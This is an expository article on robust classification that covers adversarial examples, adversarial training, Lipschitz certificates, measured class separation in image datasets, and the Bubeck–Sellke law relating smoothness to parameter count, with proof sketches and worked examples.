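# Robust classification: its computational hardness and the number of parameters a Lipschitz model needs

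## What makes a classifier robust, and does a robust one exist?

Robust classification is the part of machine learning that studies classifiers whose answers stay the same under small, deliberate changes to the input. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "7" for a scanned digit. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that neural networks, by then very good at this task, would change their answer when someone altered an image too slightly for a person to notice. Years of work on defences have reduced the problem without removing it. Researchers have tried to explain why in two ways. One concerns how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, a model needs to be robust. The other concerns whether any reasonably fast procedure can find a robust classifier. Both start from the same definitions, and from the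 fact that for many problems a robust classifier exists in theory.

### Scores, parameters and training

An input x is a list of d numbers. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, d is 784, with one brightness value between 0 and 1 for each of the 28 by 28 pixels. With two classes, A and B, a classifier usually computes a single real number f(x), called the score, and outputs A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary. With more classes, the model computes one score per class and picks the highest, and most of the two-class theory extends to this case by comparing scores in pairs.

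A neural network computes the score through a long chain of simple units. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes one such unit, the neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights and biases are the model's parameters, and p is the number of parameters. During training, the architecture, meaning the number of neurons and their wiring, stays fixed while an algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps until the model does well on n labelled examples. An architecture with p parameters is therefore a family of functions, one for each setting of the parameters, and training picks one of them.

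### Adversarial examples and robust error

Suppose a classifier correctly recognises a photograph of a panda. An attacker adds faint noise, and the classifier now labels the photograph a wombat, although a person would still see a panda. The altered photograph is an adversarial example. Petersen and Zech define this by three conditions: the altered input lies within a set distance of the original, the two have the same true class (roughly, the class a human would give them), and the classifier labels the original correctly but the altered version incorrectly. Without the condition on the true class, repainting the panda as a wombat could count as an adversarial example.

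Distance can be measured in several ways. The Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so an attacker under an ℓ∞ limit may change every pixel slightly. Most of the image experiments below use ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

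For any choice of distance, the robustness radius r is the largest change to an input for which the classifier must not change its predicted class. The robust test error is the share of new examples that the classifier gets wrong after some change of size at most r, including no change at all. The robust training error is the same share among the n training examples. When r = 0, these are the ordinary test and training errors.

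*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that computing a network's robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general. Even approximating it is difficult. Experimenters mostly run an attack and count its successes, which gives only a lower bound on the robust error, since a stronger attack might succeed more often. For example, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained an MNIST network to be robust. Its accuracy was 93.2% against a 40-step attack, but 89.3% against an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

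That paper also set out the standard defence, adversarial training, as a problem with two layers:

minimise over the parameters θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over changes δ of size at most r of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part is an attack that starts from a random point near the image. It repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back to within distance r of the image if it has gone further. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered images instead of the originals.

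Adversarial training makes networks much more robust, but still leaves them far from reliable under attack. On CIFAR-10, the best network of Mądry and colleagues (2017) classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on one architecture. The ordinarily trained network had 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack, while the adversarially trained network had 83.5% and 43.5%.

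### The Lipschitz constant and what it certifies

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because another attack might work. Proving that no attack can work requires a limit on how fast the score can change, such as the Lipschitz constant L. This is the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| divided by the distance between x and x′, over all pairs of inputs. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, describe it loosely as a bound on the slope of f, meaning that moving the input by ε changes the output by at most Lε.

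The guarantee follows in one line. Say f(x) is positive, and an attacker moves the input a distance t to x′. Then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·t,

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as t is less than f(x)/L. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative scores. So the score cannot change sign within distance |f(x)|/L of x. If the score is 0.8 and L is 2, no change smaller than 0.4 can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses and however much computing power is available. If the answer was right to begin with, x has no adversarial example within that radius.

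The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the score to L. Multiplying f by ten also multiplies L by ten, so the radius doesn't change. Calling a model's Lipschitz constant small is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the scores is fixed, for instance by requiring a score of +1 on one class and −1 on the other. With that convention, the certified radius at a well-fitted example is 1/L.

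The certificate is also conservative, because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space and the function may be much flatter around the inputs that matter. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* accepts this limitation for the sake of speed. It uses models with L fixed at 1 and measures the share of examples whose certificate covers the required radius. This share, the certified accuracy, can never exceed the true robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues instead estimated slopes locally, as the steepest change in the outputs that a search could find within the attack radius of each test image. On CIFAR-10 the average was 426 for the ordinarily trained network and 26 for the adversarially trained one. Although the formula for adversarial training contains no Lipschitz term, a flatter function near the data seems to be a large part of what the method achieves in practice.

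### A robust classifier for any two separated classes

Does a function with a small L and large scores of the right sign exist? It does whenever the classes keep their distance. Suppose every input in class A is at least 2γ away from every input in class B, and write dist(x, A) for the distance from x to the nearest member of A. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, use the score

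f\*(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B)).

The distance to A is zero on A, so f\* equals 1 there, and f\* equals −1 on B. The classifier therefore makes no errors on either class. We still need to bound the slope of f\*.

Write a and b for the distances from x to A and to B, and a′ and b′ for the distances from a second point x′, which lies t away from x. Moving by t changes the distance to any set by at most t, so a′ differs from a by at most t, and b′ from b likewise. Putting the two fractions over a common denominator gives

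f\*(x) − f\*(x′) = 2(b·a′ − a·b′) / ((a + b)(a′ + b′)).

The bracket on top equals b(a′ − a) + a(b − b′), which is at most (a + b)·t in size. The factor a + b cancels, leaving a difference of at most 2t/(a′ + b′). Finally, a′ + b′ is at least 2γ, because going from A to B by way of x′ cannot be shorter than the gap between them. The difference is at most t/γ, and the Lipschitz constant of f\* is at most 1/γ. The certificate then gives a radius of 1 divided by 1/γ, which is γ. Every member of A or B keeps its correct label under any change smaller than γ. (At exactly γ the score can be zero.)

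For example, suppose A is the point 0 on a line and B is the point 4, so that 2γ = 4 and γ = 2. Between the points, dist(x, B) is 4 − x and dist(x, A) is x, so f\*(x) = 1 − x/2. The score falls steadily from 1 to −1 with slope 1/2, as expected, and crosses zero at x = 2. At x = 1 the score is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, exactly the distance to the boundary. At x = 6 the score is −0.5 and the certified radius is again 1, although the boundary is 4 away, because the function is flatter here than at its steepest.

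Yang and colleagues prove the same for any number of classes, with a rule that picks the class whose nearest member is closest.

The condition is also close to necessary. If an input from A and an input from B lie within 2r of each other, the point halfway between them is within r of both, so a robust classifier would have to give it both labels, which is impossible. Whether a robust classifier exists therefore depends on the robustness ratio ρ = r/γ. One exists when ρ is below 1, but there is less freedom in where to draw the boundary as ρ approaches 1.

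### How far apart real images are

Yang and colleagues measured the gap on four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet photo collection sorted into nine classes). For each training and test image, they used exact search to find the nearest training image of a different class in ℓ∞ distance. The table gives the smallest distances they found within the training set and between the test and training sets. Its last column takes the distance within the training set as 2γ.

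| Dataset | Usual attack radius r | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | ρ = r/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

The threshold for these distances is 2r, because an attacker can move a point from either class by up to r. All four datasets exceed it. SVHN is the closest to the threshold, with a gap of 0.094 against a 2r of 0.062. Yang and colleagues summarise the separation as three to seven times the usual radius, which fits the first three rows, but for Restricted ImageNet it is 36 times. The result also depends on the choice of radius. Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST with r = 0.3, three times the radius in the table, which raises ρ to about 0.81. A robust classifier is still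 possible at that radius, but the separation exceeds 2r by much less.

These figures leave out a handful of images. In SVHN, one picture appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and another digit is clearly mislabelled. Yang and colleagues dropped three of the 73,257 training examples. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicated pictures labelled both cat and dog, and two very noisy images. With the duplicates included, the separation of both datasets is zero, so no classifier can be perfectly robust on them, or even perfectly accurate. In practice, this affects only a few examples in tens of thousands.

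Noise in the labels makes robust classification harder, even when the images stay the same. When Yang and colleagues reassigned the labels at random, the smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST, from 0.094 to 0.012 on SVHN, and to zero on Restricted ImageNet. Images of the same class are closer together than images of different classes, so random labels force the classifier to tell near neighbours apart.

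A more serious reservation is that the theorem about f\* needs the gap to hold between all the images that could ever turn up, and no one can measure that from a sample. The test-to-training distances are somewhat reassuring, because if images from different classes often came close, some would probably have shown up among the thousands of test images. Yang and colleagues also trained standard networks on the test images and reached 99.98% accuracy under attack on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. So ordinary architectures can represent a function that resists that attack on those images, but this doesn't show whether they can represent one that also works on images nobody has collected yet.

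No robust classifier exists once the perturbation radius is large enough. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so a classifier cannot tell the classes apart.

The function f\* is also impractical, because its formula requires the complete classes and we only have a sample of them. If we build f\* from the training set alone, it gives each input the class of the nearest training image. This rule is crude for photographs and requires storing all n images of d numbers each, or about 154 million numbers for CIFAR-10. Huster and colleagues, who give a similar construction, warn that their function would probably do poorly on new examples, and that its existence doesn't show how easy it is to learn a good one.

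### Why trained classifiers are still not robust

If robust classifiers exist for problems like these, something must be stopping us from getting them. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons for the vulnerability of all known classifiers, and treat them as mutually exclusive:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much training data.
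- Limited data would be enough in principle, but finding the classifier takes too much computation.
- "We just have not found the right algorithm yet."

The explanation that no robust classifier exists looks wrong for the standard datasets at the usual radii. Its theoretical support comes from models of how images arise. Fawzi and colleagues, whose work Bubeck and colleagues discuss, suppose that a smooth function turns random Gaussian noise into images. In high dimensions, a small shift in that noise is enough to cross any classifier's boundary, and if the function is smooth enough, the image also changes only slightly. But people classify images robustly and with few errors, so real images probably do not fit the assumption. The measured gaps are also evidence against this explanation.

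Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or model. In their example, each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and the two centres are about √d apart. A single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that withstands ℓ∞ changes of constant size takes on the order of √d examples.

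Bubeck and colleagues answer that this requirement is modest. They show that if a list of N candidate classifiers is sure to contain a robust one, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough to find it, because each example helps rule out bad candidates. In the Gaussian example, N is about 2^d, so roughly d examples are enough. But the method requires such a list and checks every candidate on it, which is impractical for 2^d candidates.

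Experiments support the data explanation more than one would expect from this argument. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues resisted the attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also identifies the difficulty as learning robust classifiers that generalize to new inputs, and stresses the amount of training data. But a poor training method or an unsuitable architecture could also produce a gap between training and test performance, so the gap alone does not show that data is the bottleneck.

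Classifiers may lack robustness because finding a robust one takes too much computation. Bubeck and colleagues set out to support this explanation by constructing a task in which a robust classifier exists and a few examples are enough to determine it, yet a broad class of learning algorithms needs exponentially many steps to find it. Their task is artificial, so it doesn't show whether photographs behave the same way.

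**The training algorithm may be at fault.** Anyone who proposes a defence is in effect betting on this explanation. Yang and colleagues favour it, concluding that robust training loses accuracy because of current methods and not because of anything inherent in the data. They have some evidence that the training recipe matters. They added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to a relative of adversarial training called TRADES. This raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4% on SVHN, but only from 46.6% to 49.0% on CIFAR-10.

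The list allows a classifier to be any function, but training can only return a function that the chosen architecture can compute. A robust classifier may exist that the model has too few parameters to compute. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, raised this possibility and constructed tasks in which every simple classifier is fragile and robust ones exist but are more complex, in some cases exponentially so. Mądry and colleagues had already seen something similar in practice. Their smallest networks could learn to classify accurately with ordinary training, but under adversarial training they assigned every image to the same class.

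A small example shows how a model can be large enough for accuracy but too small for robustness. Suppose class A contains the points (0, 1) and (20, 1) in the plane, and class B contains (10, −1). The horizontal axis separates the classes, so a straight-line classifier, which has three parameters, is accurate. Its robustness radius is 1. No other line does better, because a line with both A points on one side also has their midpoint, (10, 1), on that side, and the midpoint is only 2 away from the B point. But the nearest points of different classes are about 10.2 apart, so f\*, whose boundary bends around the B point, is robust up to a radius of about 5.1.

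More computing time does not help here, because the best straight line has radius 1 however long the search runs. Likewise, any architecture of fixed size has a lowest robust error that no amount of training can beat. Mądry and colleagues note that the best achievable value of their own formula, for a given set of allowed changes, depends entirely on the architecture. If computation were the obstacle, the family would contain a robust classifier and a long enough search would find it, but when the obstacle is size, the only remedy is a larger or differently built model. Training that model also takes computing time, but it provides a different set of functions to search.

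In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, a model with p parameters that closely fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant L of at least about √(nd/p). They speculated that robust models for ImageNet might not exist yet because the networks trained on it were a couple of orders of magnitude too small.

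## Why does a smoother fit to noisy data need more parameters?

A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height, which are enough to fit two points. More generally, fitting n numbers takes roughly n parameters, whatever the dimension d of the inputs. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a smooth fit, meaning one with a small Lipschitz constant, can take d times as many parameters if the labels are noisy and the model reproduces some of the noise.

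### The theorem

The model's score f(x) has to match a label y between −1 and 1. With two classes, the labels are +1 and −1. The noise level σ² is the part of the labels' variance that the inputs do not explain. It is 0 if each input determines its label, and 1 if the labels are fair coin flips. A model that outputs each input's true average label has a mean squared error of about σ². To get a noticeably lower error on the training set, a model has to memorise some of the noise.

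Suppose its mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε, so that it fits below the noise level by a margin ε. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability over the draw of the training data, every such function that the architecture can compute has

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. The inputs must satisfy a condition named isoperimetry, which the proof below explains, and the parameters must stay within bounds.

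Solving for p gives

p ≥ (ε/σ)² · nd/L².

When the labels are coin flips and the fit is perfect, ε and σ both equal 1 and the required number of parameters is nd/L². This number is inversely proportional to the square of the Lipschitz constant L, not to L itself as people often say, so halving L quadruples it.

A perfect fit needs fewer parameters when the labels are less noisy, because it has ε = σ², which makes the factor (ε/σ)² equal to σ². If every image has a clear class but someone flipped 2% of the ±1 labels at random, the average label for an image is 0.96 in size, and σ² is 1 − 0.96², or about 0.08. A perfect fit then needs about 8% of nd/L² parameters.

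The theorem also assumes that inputs typically have a length of about 1. This scale matters because multiplying every input by ten, while keeping the outputs the same, divides L by ten. On the theorem's scale, if L = 1, the input must change by about its own length to change the output by 1.

### One smooth function and random labels

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips and the model must match every label exactly. The first step is to find the probability that a single function f, chosen before anyone has seen the data, fits them.

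Isoperimetry provides the answer. A distribution of inputs satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d·t² / (2c·L²) ).

Here E f is the average of f over the distribution, and c is a constant that depends on the distribution and is around 1 in the standard examples. So every Lipschitz function is nearly constant on most of the distribution, and increasingly so as d grows.

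An example on a sphere makes this plausible. Take random points on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, and let f(x) be the first coordinate, which has L = 1 and runs from −1 at one pole to +1 at the other. The squares of a point's 100 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.1 in size. Almost all the points are therefore near the equator, where f is close to 0. With c = 1, the formula puts the chance that f is 0.5 or more away from its average below 1 in 100,000. Isoperimetry means that all Lipschitz functions, not just the first coordinate, concentrate near their averages in this way. Isoperimetry also holds for suitably scaled Gaussian distributions and for uniform distributions on cubes.

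Suppose the average of f is zero or negative. To output +1, f must then be at least 1 above its average, which happens with probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). We call +1 the hard label for f in this case, and −1 the hard label if the average is positive. The labels are coin flips, so about half of the n examples get the hard label. Since the examples are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that f fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/(4cL²)), or exp(−nd/L²) if we ignore the constants as Bubeck and Sellke do in their informal version.

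Any function, smooth or not, has at most a 2^(−n) chance of matching n coin flips. For n = 60,000, that is about e^(−42,000). With d = 100 and L = 1, the isoperimetric bound is about e^(−1,500,000), so smoothness makes a fit much less likely. At L = 10, the isoperimetric bound no longer improves on 2^(−n), because its value for one hard label is 2·e^(−0.5), or about 1.2, and a probability can never exceed 1.

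*The Price of Robustness* (2026) shows that, in the general case, isoperimetry improves on Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, only when L is below about √(d/c). The factor d in the law comes entirely from this improvement. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves a weaker lower bound on L, about ε√(n/p).

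### From one function to a whole architecture

Training doesn't fix a function in advance. It searches through a great many of them and picks one that suits the data. To allow for this, suppose that the architecture could compute only N different functions, all with Lipschitz constant at most L. The chance that at least one of them fits is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound:

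N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp( log N − nd/L² ).

If log N is well below nd/L², almost certainly none of the N functions fits the data. The argument doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so a better algorithm would not help.

An architecture with p continuous parameters can compute infinitely many functions, but nearly identical parameter settings give nearly identical functions, so we can round each parameter to a grid. With m grid values per parameter there are m^p settings, so log N = p·log m. Computers already do this rounding, since a 32-bit parameter can take at most 2^32 values. With p such parameters there are at most 2^(32p) functions, and log N is at most about 22p. Either way, log N is at most p times a logarithm, so the condition that log N must reach nd/L² becomes p ≥ nd/L², up to that logarithm.

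Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, carries out this step with explicit constants. Rounding the parameters of a smooth function might produce a steeper one, to which the bound for a single function no longer applies. Peter therefore takes the grid points, or "net", only from parameter settings whose functions have Lipschitz constant at most L. The points are close enough together that, for every such function, the net contains one whose output is within ε/16 of it at every input. The net needs at most (48WJ/ε)^p points, where W is the width of the set of allowed parameter settings and J limits how fast the outputs change with the parameters. With unbounded parameters, W would be infinite and this limit on the net's size would be useless.

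### Fitting only part of the noise

In practice, models don't match every label exactly, and most labels aren't coin flips. The general proof splits each label into y = g(x) + z, where g(x) is the average label for the input x and z is noise with mean zero. For each training example,

(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² = (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² − 2zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) + zᵢ².

Average this over the training set. The left side is at most σ² − ε, because the model fits below the noise level. On the right, the first term can't be negative, and the last averages to about σ² when n is large. So the middle term has to make up the difference:

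average of zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) ≥ about ε/2.

The true average g does not depend on the noise in this sample, so the products zᵢ·g(xᵢ) average to nearly zero. That leaves the products zᵢ·f(xᵢ), whose average must be at least about ε/2. The model's outputs therefore have to be higher where the noise was positive and lower where it was negative.

For a fixed smooth function, this would be a remarkable coincidence. By isoperimetry, f(xᵢ) usually stays within about L/√d of its average E f (taking c as 1). The constant part E f contributes almost nothing, because the noise itself averages to about zero. Each remaining product zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − E f) has a typical size of σL/√d and is as likely to help as to hurt. Averaging n independent products shrinks the typical size by √n, to σL/√(nd). Reaching ε/2 therefore has a probability of about

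exp( −ε²nd / (σ²L²) ),

constants aside. Combining this with the union bound and log N ≈ p gives p ≥ (ε/σ)²·nd/L², which is the theorem.

The ratio ε/σ also comes from this. The 2021 conference version of Bubeck and Sellke's paper has ε instead, because its proof used only the fact that no noise term exceeds 2 in size. The later version is stronger when there is little noise. At σ = 0.1, it raises the lower bound on L tenfold and the required number of parameters a hundredfold.

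For example, with coin-flip labels, n = 60,000, d = 100 and L = 1, a function chosen in advance typically has a correlation of about 0.0004 with the noise. A perfect fit needs a correlation of at least 0.5, which is more than 1,200 times as large.

### An example with 60,000 points

The table shows nd/L² for the same n and d at several values of L.

| Lipschitz constant L | Parameters, nd/L² | Parameters per example |
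|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,500,000 | 25 |
| 5 | 240,000 | 4 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1 |

At L = √d = 10, the number of parameters required has fallen to n, the usual number for a fit with no smoothness constraint. Allowing a steeper function reduces it little further. Peter proves, following an earlier result by Wu and colleagues, that fitting below the noise level takes on the order of nε² parameters, up to logarithmic factors, however steep the function is.

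These figures are only orders of magnitude. L = 1 stands for a small constant, since fitting labels +1 and −1 at two points a distance √2 apart requires L to be at least √2.

The constants in the proofs are also very weak. Peter's version of the law and Bubeck and Sellke's both have a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. Solving for p squares this factor, which divides the requirement by about 262,000. For coin-flip labels and L = 1, the theorem guarantees only that p times a logarithm is at least about 23. Nobody claims that these constants are the best possible, but with them the theorem does not rule out any network that someone might seriously train on 60,000 examples. The theorem shows how the required size grows with n, d and 1/L. Evidence that nd/L² is also roughly the right number comes from building functions of about that size.

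### Functions that come close to the bound

Random points on a unit sphere in many dimensions are almost all about √2 apart. Unless n is enormous compared with d, every pair is at least 1 apart with high probability. This leaves room for a simple smooth fit. Around each training point xᵢ, place a bump, a function that equals 1 at xᵢ and falls steadily to zero at a distance of 1/2. Then multiply each bump by its label and add them up:

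f(x) = y₁·bump(‖x − x₁‖) + … + yₙ·bump(‖x − xₙ‖).

The bumps don't overlap, so f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example, and the slope never exceeds 2. Writing down this function requires the d coordinates and the label of each training point, or n(d + 1) numbers. In the example that is 6.06 million, consistent with the first row of the table.

The law implies that a smooth fit to labels that are pure noise cannot use far fewer parameters than the nearest-image rule discussed earlier, which seemed wasteful because it stores all n images of d numbers each.

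A neural network can do the same job. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, describe one with a single neuron per training example and a Lipschitz constant of 10. The neurons are of the common ReLU type, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. On the unit sphere, the neuron

max( 0, 10·(xᵢ·x − 0.9) )

outputs 1 at xᵢ and 0 wherever the dot product xᵢ·x is below 0.9. With high probability that includes all the other training points. The same paper conjectured the law for two-layer networks, including those with unbounded weights, and Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, has now proved it up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear networks.

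When the number of parameters p is below nd, Bubeck and Sellke project the inputs onto a fixed subspace of p/n dimensions and then place the bumps there. The projection multiplies typical distances by √(p/(nd)), so the bumps have to be proportionally narrower and steeper. The resulting Lipschitz constant is about √(nd/p), which matches the law.

In the example, projecting from 100 dimensions to 25 halves the distances. This doubles the slope and cuts the number of parameters to about 1.5 million, the same tradeoff as between the first two rows of the table. The method works until the number of parameters falls to about n times a logarithmic factor. It fails before reaching a single dimension, because 60,000 points on a line would be too close together.

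A smooth fit to noisy data needs more parameters because of isoperimetry. The wide separation between random points, typically √2 times the radius, makes a smooth fit possible by leaving room for broad, gentle bumps. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022) incorrectly puts the points a full diameter apart and attributes the need for extra parameters to this distance.

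### Distillation and pruning

The theorem also covers small networks made by shrinking large ones, because it applies to every function the small architecture can compute, whatever method produced the parameters. In distillation, a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. If it imitates them so well that it also fits the noisy labels, its L must satisfy the bound with its own, smaller p. In the example, going from 6 million parameters to 60,000 would raise the smallest possible L from about 1 to about 10.

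The law no longer applies if the small network learns the large network's general behaviour but not the memorised noise, so the small network can remain smooth. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level avoids the need for a large model for the same reason.

Pruning sets most of a network's weights to zero. Suppose it leaves 300,000 of 6 million weights, or 5%. Only the surviving weights should count toward p, because the union bound depends on the number of possible functions, N, and log N is still roughly proportional to the number of surviving weights. Specifying a pruned network means specifying which weights survive and what their values are. Choosing 300,000 weights out of 6 million takes about 1.7 million bits, which is less than 6 bits per surviving weight, while each value takes 32 bits.

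*No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) refines this count by replacing p with an effective parameter count. Up to logarithmic factors, this equals the number of surviving weights plus the mutual information between the pruning pattern and the training data, which measures how many bits the pattern reveals about the data. The mutual information is zero if the pattern is picked at random before training, so the effective count is 300,000. If the pattern depends on the data, the mutual information can be as high as 1.7 million bits, which gives an effective count of around 2 million, still well short of 6 million.

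Kumar and colleagues use this to explain a puzzle about pruning. Some small subnetworks train as well as the full network, but the known way of finding them requires training the full network first, often repeatedly. Attempts to find them before training have mostly failed, and Frankle and colleagues had earlier found that the most popular methods barely beat random pruning. Kumar and colleagues argue that a pattern found through training contains information about the data and acts as a set of extra parameters. Their experiments fit this, since networks pruned with the help of training had a higher capacity than equally sparse ones pruned beforehand. But estimating the mutual information between the pattern and the data was practical only for some networks, and they assume that it is high for pruning in general.

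### A limit on overfitting

The law can also be solved for ε, which gives

ε ≤ σL · √(p/(nd)),

again up to constants and logarithms. This is the most that a model with p parameters and Lipschitz constant L can push its training error below the noise level. No model can have an expected error below σ² on new data, so this is a limit on how far memorised noise can flatter the training error. Bubeck and Sellke accordingly also interpret their result as a generalisation bound, meaning a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training set.

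Learning theorists often measure a family's capacity to overfit by the largest correlation its functions can reach with random signs attached to the training inputs. For p parameters and n training examples, the usual estimate is about √(p/n). This is no use once p exceeds n, because a correlation between quantities of size at most 1 can't exceed 1. For functions of d-dimensional inputs with Lipschitz constant L, the argument above improves the estimate to about L√(p/(nd)). With p = 600,000, n = 60,000, d = 100 and L = 1, the usual estimate is 3.2 and the new one is 0.32. A smooth network can therefore have ten times as many parameters as training examples and still be unable to memorise most of the noise.

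A smooth model with far fewer than nd/L² parameters cannot memorise the noise. This favours small models if the aim is to avoid memorising noise, but a smooth model that also fits every noisy label needs p to be at least about nd/L². Some researchers defend fitting the noisy labels, arguing that memorising unusual examples may help with rare cases in real data. Kumar and colleagues mention this argument and add that image classifiers commonly have a lower loss on their training data than on test data, which suggests that they do memorise some noise.

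Ordinary test accuracy doesn't require robustness. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues did well on clean test images but failed under attack. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that robustness "seems like a prerequisite to generalization," but the theorem doesn't show this.

### Large networks can still be steep

The law gives a necessary condition for fitting the noise smoothly. A model with too few parameters cannot do it, but the law doesn't guarantee that a model with enough parameters will. A large architecture can compute steep functions as well as smooth ones, and the theorem doesn't establish which of them training will find.

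A large L also doesn't show that a model is fragile at the inputs that matter, since the function may be flatter there. For instance, one could take a smooth function that captures the real pattern in the data and add an extremely narrow spike at each training point to match its noise. The result fits every label and has a huge L, but a new input will almost never land on a spike. Bubeck and Sellke similarly observe that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, and they stress that their law holds only for the maximum slope. *Paper Analysis* (2023), a blog post on the theorem, makes the same objection on practical grounds, noting that some of the best defences aim only for a low Lipschitz constant near the data.

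*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring the slope at a random new input. It multiplies the slope by the length of the input so that the result, called the sensitivity, doesn't depend on the scale of the data. A model counts as robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as n and d grow. The paper then examines whether having enough parameters is sufficient for robustness in two simplified versions of a two-layer network that fit the training data exactly.

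The first is the random features model, in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed and training adjusts only the output weights. Its sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of n, however many neurons it has. This lower bound grows slowly, since the sixth root of a million is only 10. The proof requires n to be somewhat below d^(3/2), and it applies to activation functions (the fixed nonlinear functions inside the neurons) whose slope does not average to zero over Gaussian inputs, such as tanh.

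The second is the neural tangent kernel model, which replaces the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. If the activation function is even, so that u and −u give the same value, the sensitivity is of order √(nd/p). This matches the law's lower bound, and the model becomes robust once p exceeds about nd.

In the experiments with random features, sensitivity also depended on the activation function and was much higher with tanh than with the even function u². This held for Gaussian data in 1,000 dimensions and for two classes each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 400 to 1,600 training examples.

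## Which assumptions does the law of robustness need?

The proof of the law assumes bounded parameters, isoperimetric inputs, noisy labels and a squared training error. Real networks and data may not meet all of these conditions. Some of them only make the proof easier, but the law fails without others, because small, smooth models can then fit the data perfectly.

### The two-layer conjecture

The law started as a conjecture about a simple kind of network, with no limit on its weights. A two-layer network with k neurons computes

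f(x) = a₁·ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_k·ψ(w_k·x + b_k),

where ψ is the activation function. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that if the inputs are random points on the unit sphere and the labels are coin flips, every such network that fits the data has L at least of order √(n/k). Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, so p is about kd, and √(n/k) is the same as √(nd/p).

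About n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels if the slope doesn't matter. According to the conjecture, a network of that size has L of order √d, and a constant L requires about n neurons, one per training example.

"A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks" proves weaker versions of its conjecture. One version replaces L with an upper bound on L, the length of the vector of output weights times the most that the first layer's weight matrix can stretch an input. For networks without the constants b, this product is at least √(n/k). But the product can be far larger than L, because the slopes of different neurons can cancel, so a large product doesn't prove that the function is steep.

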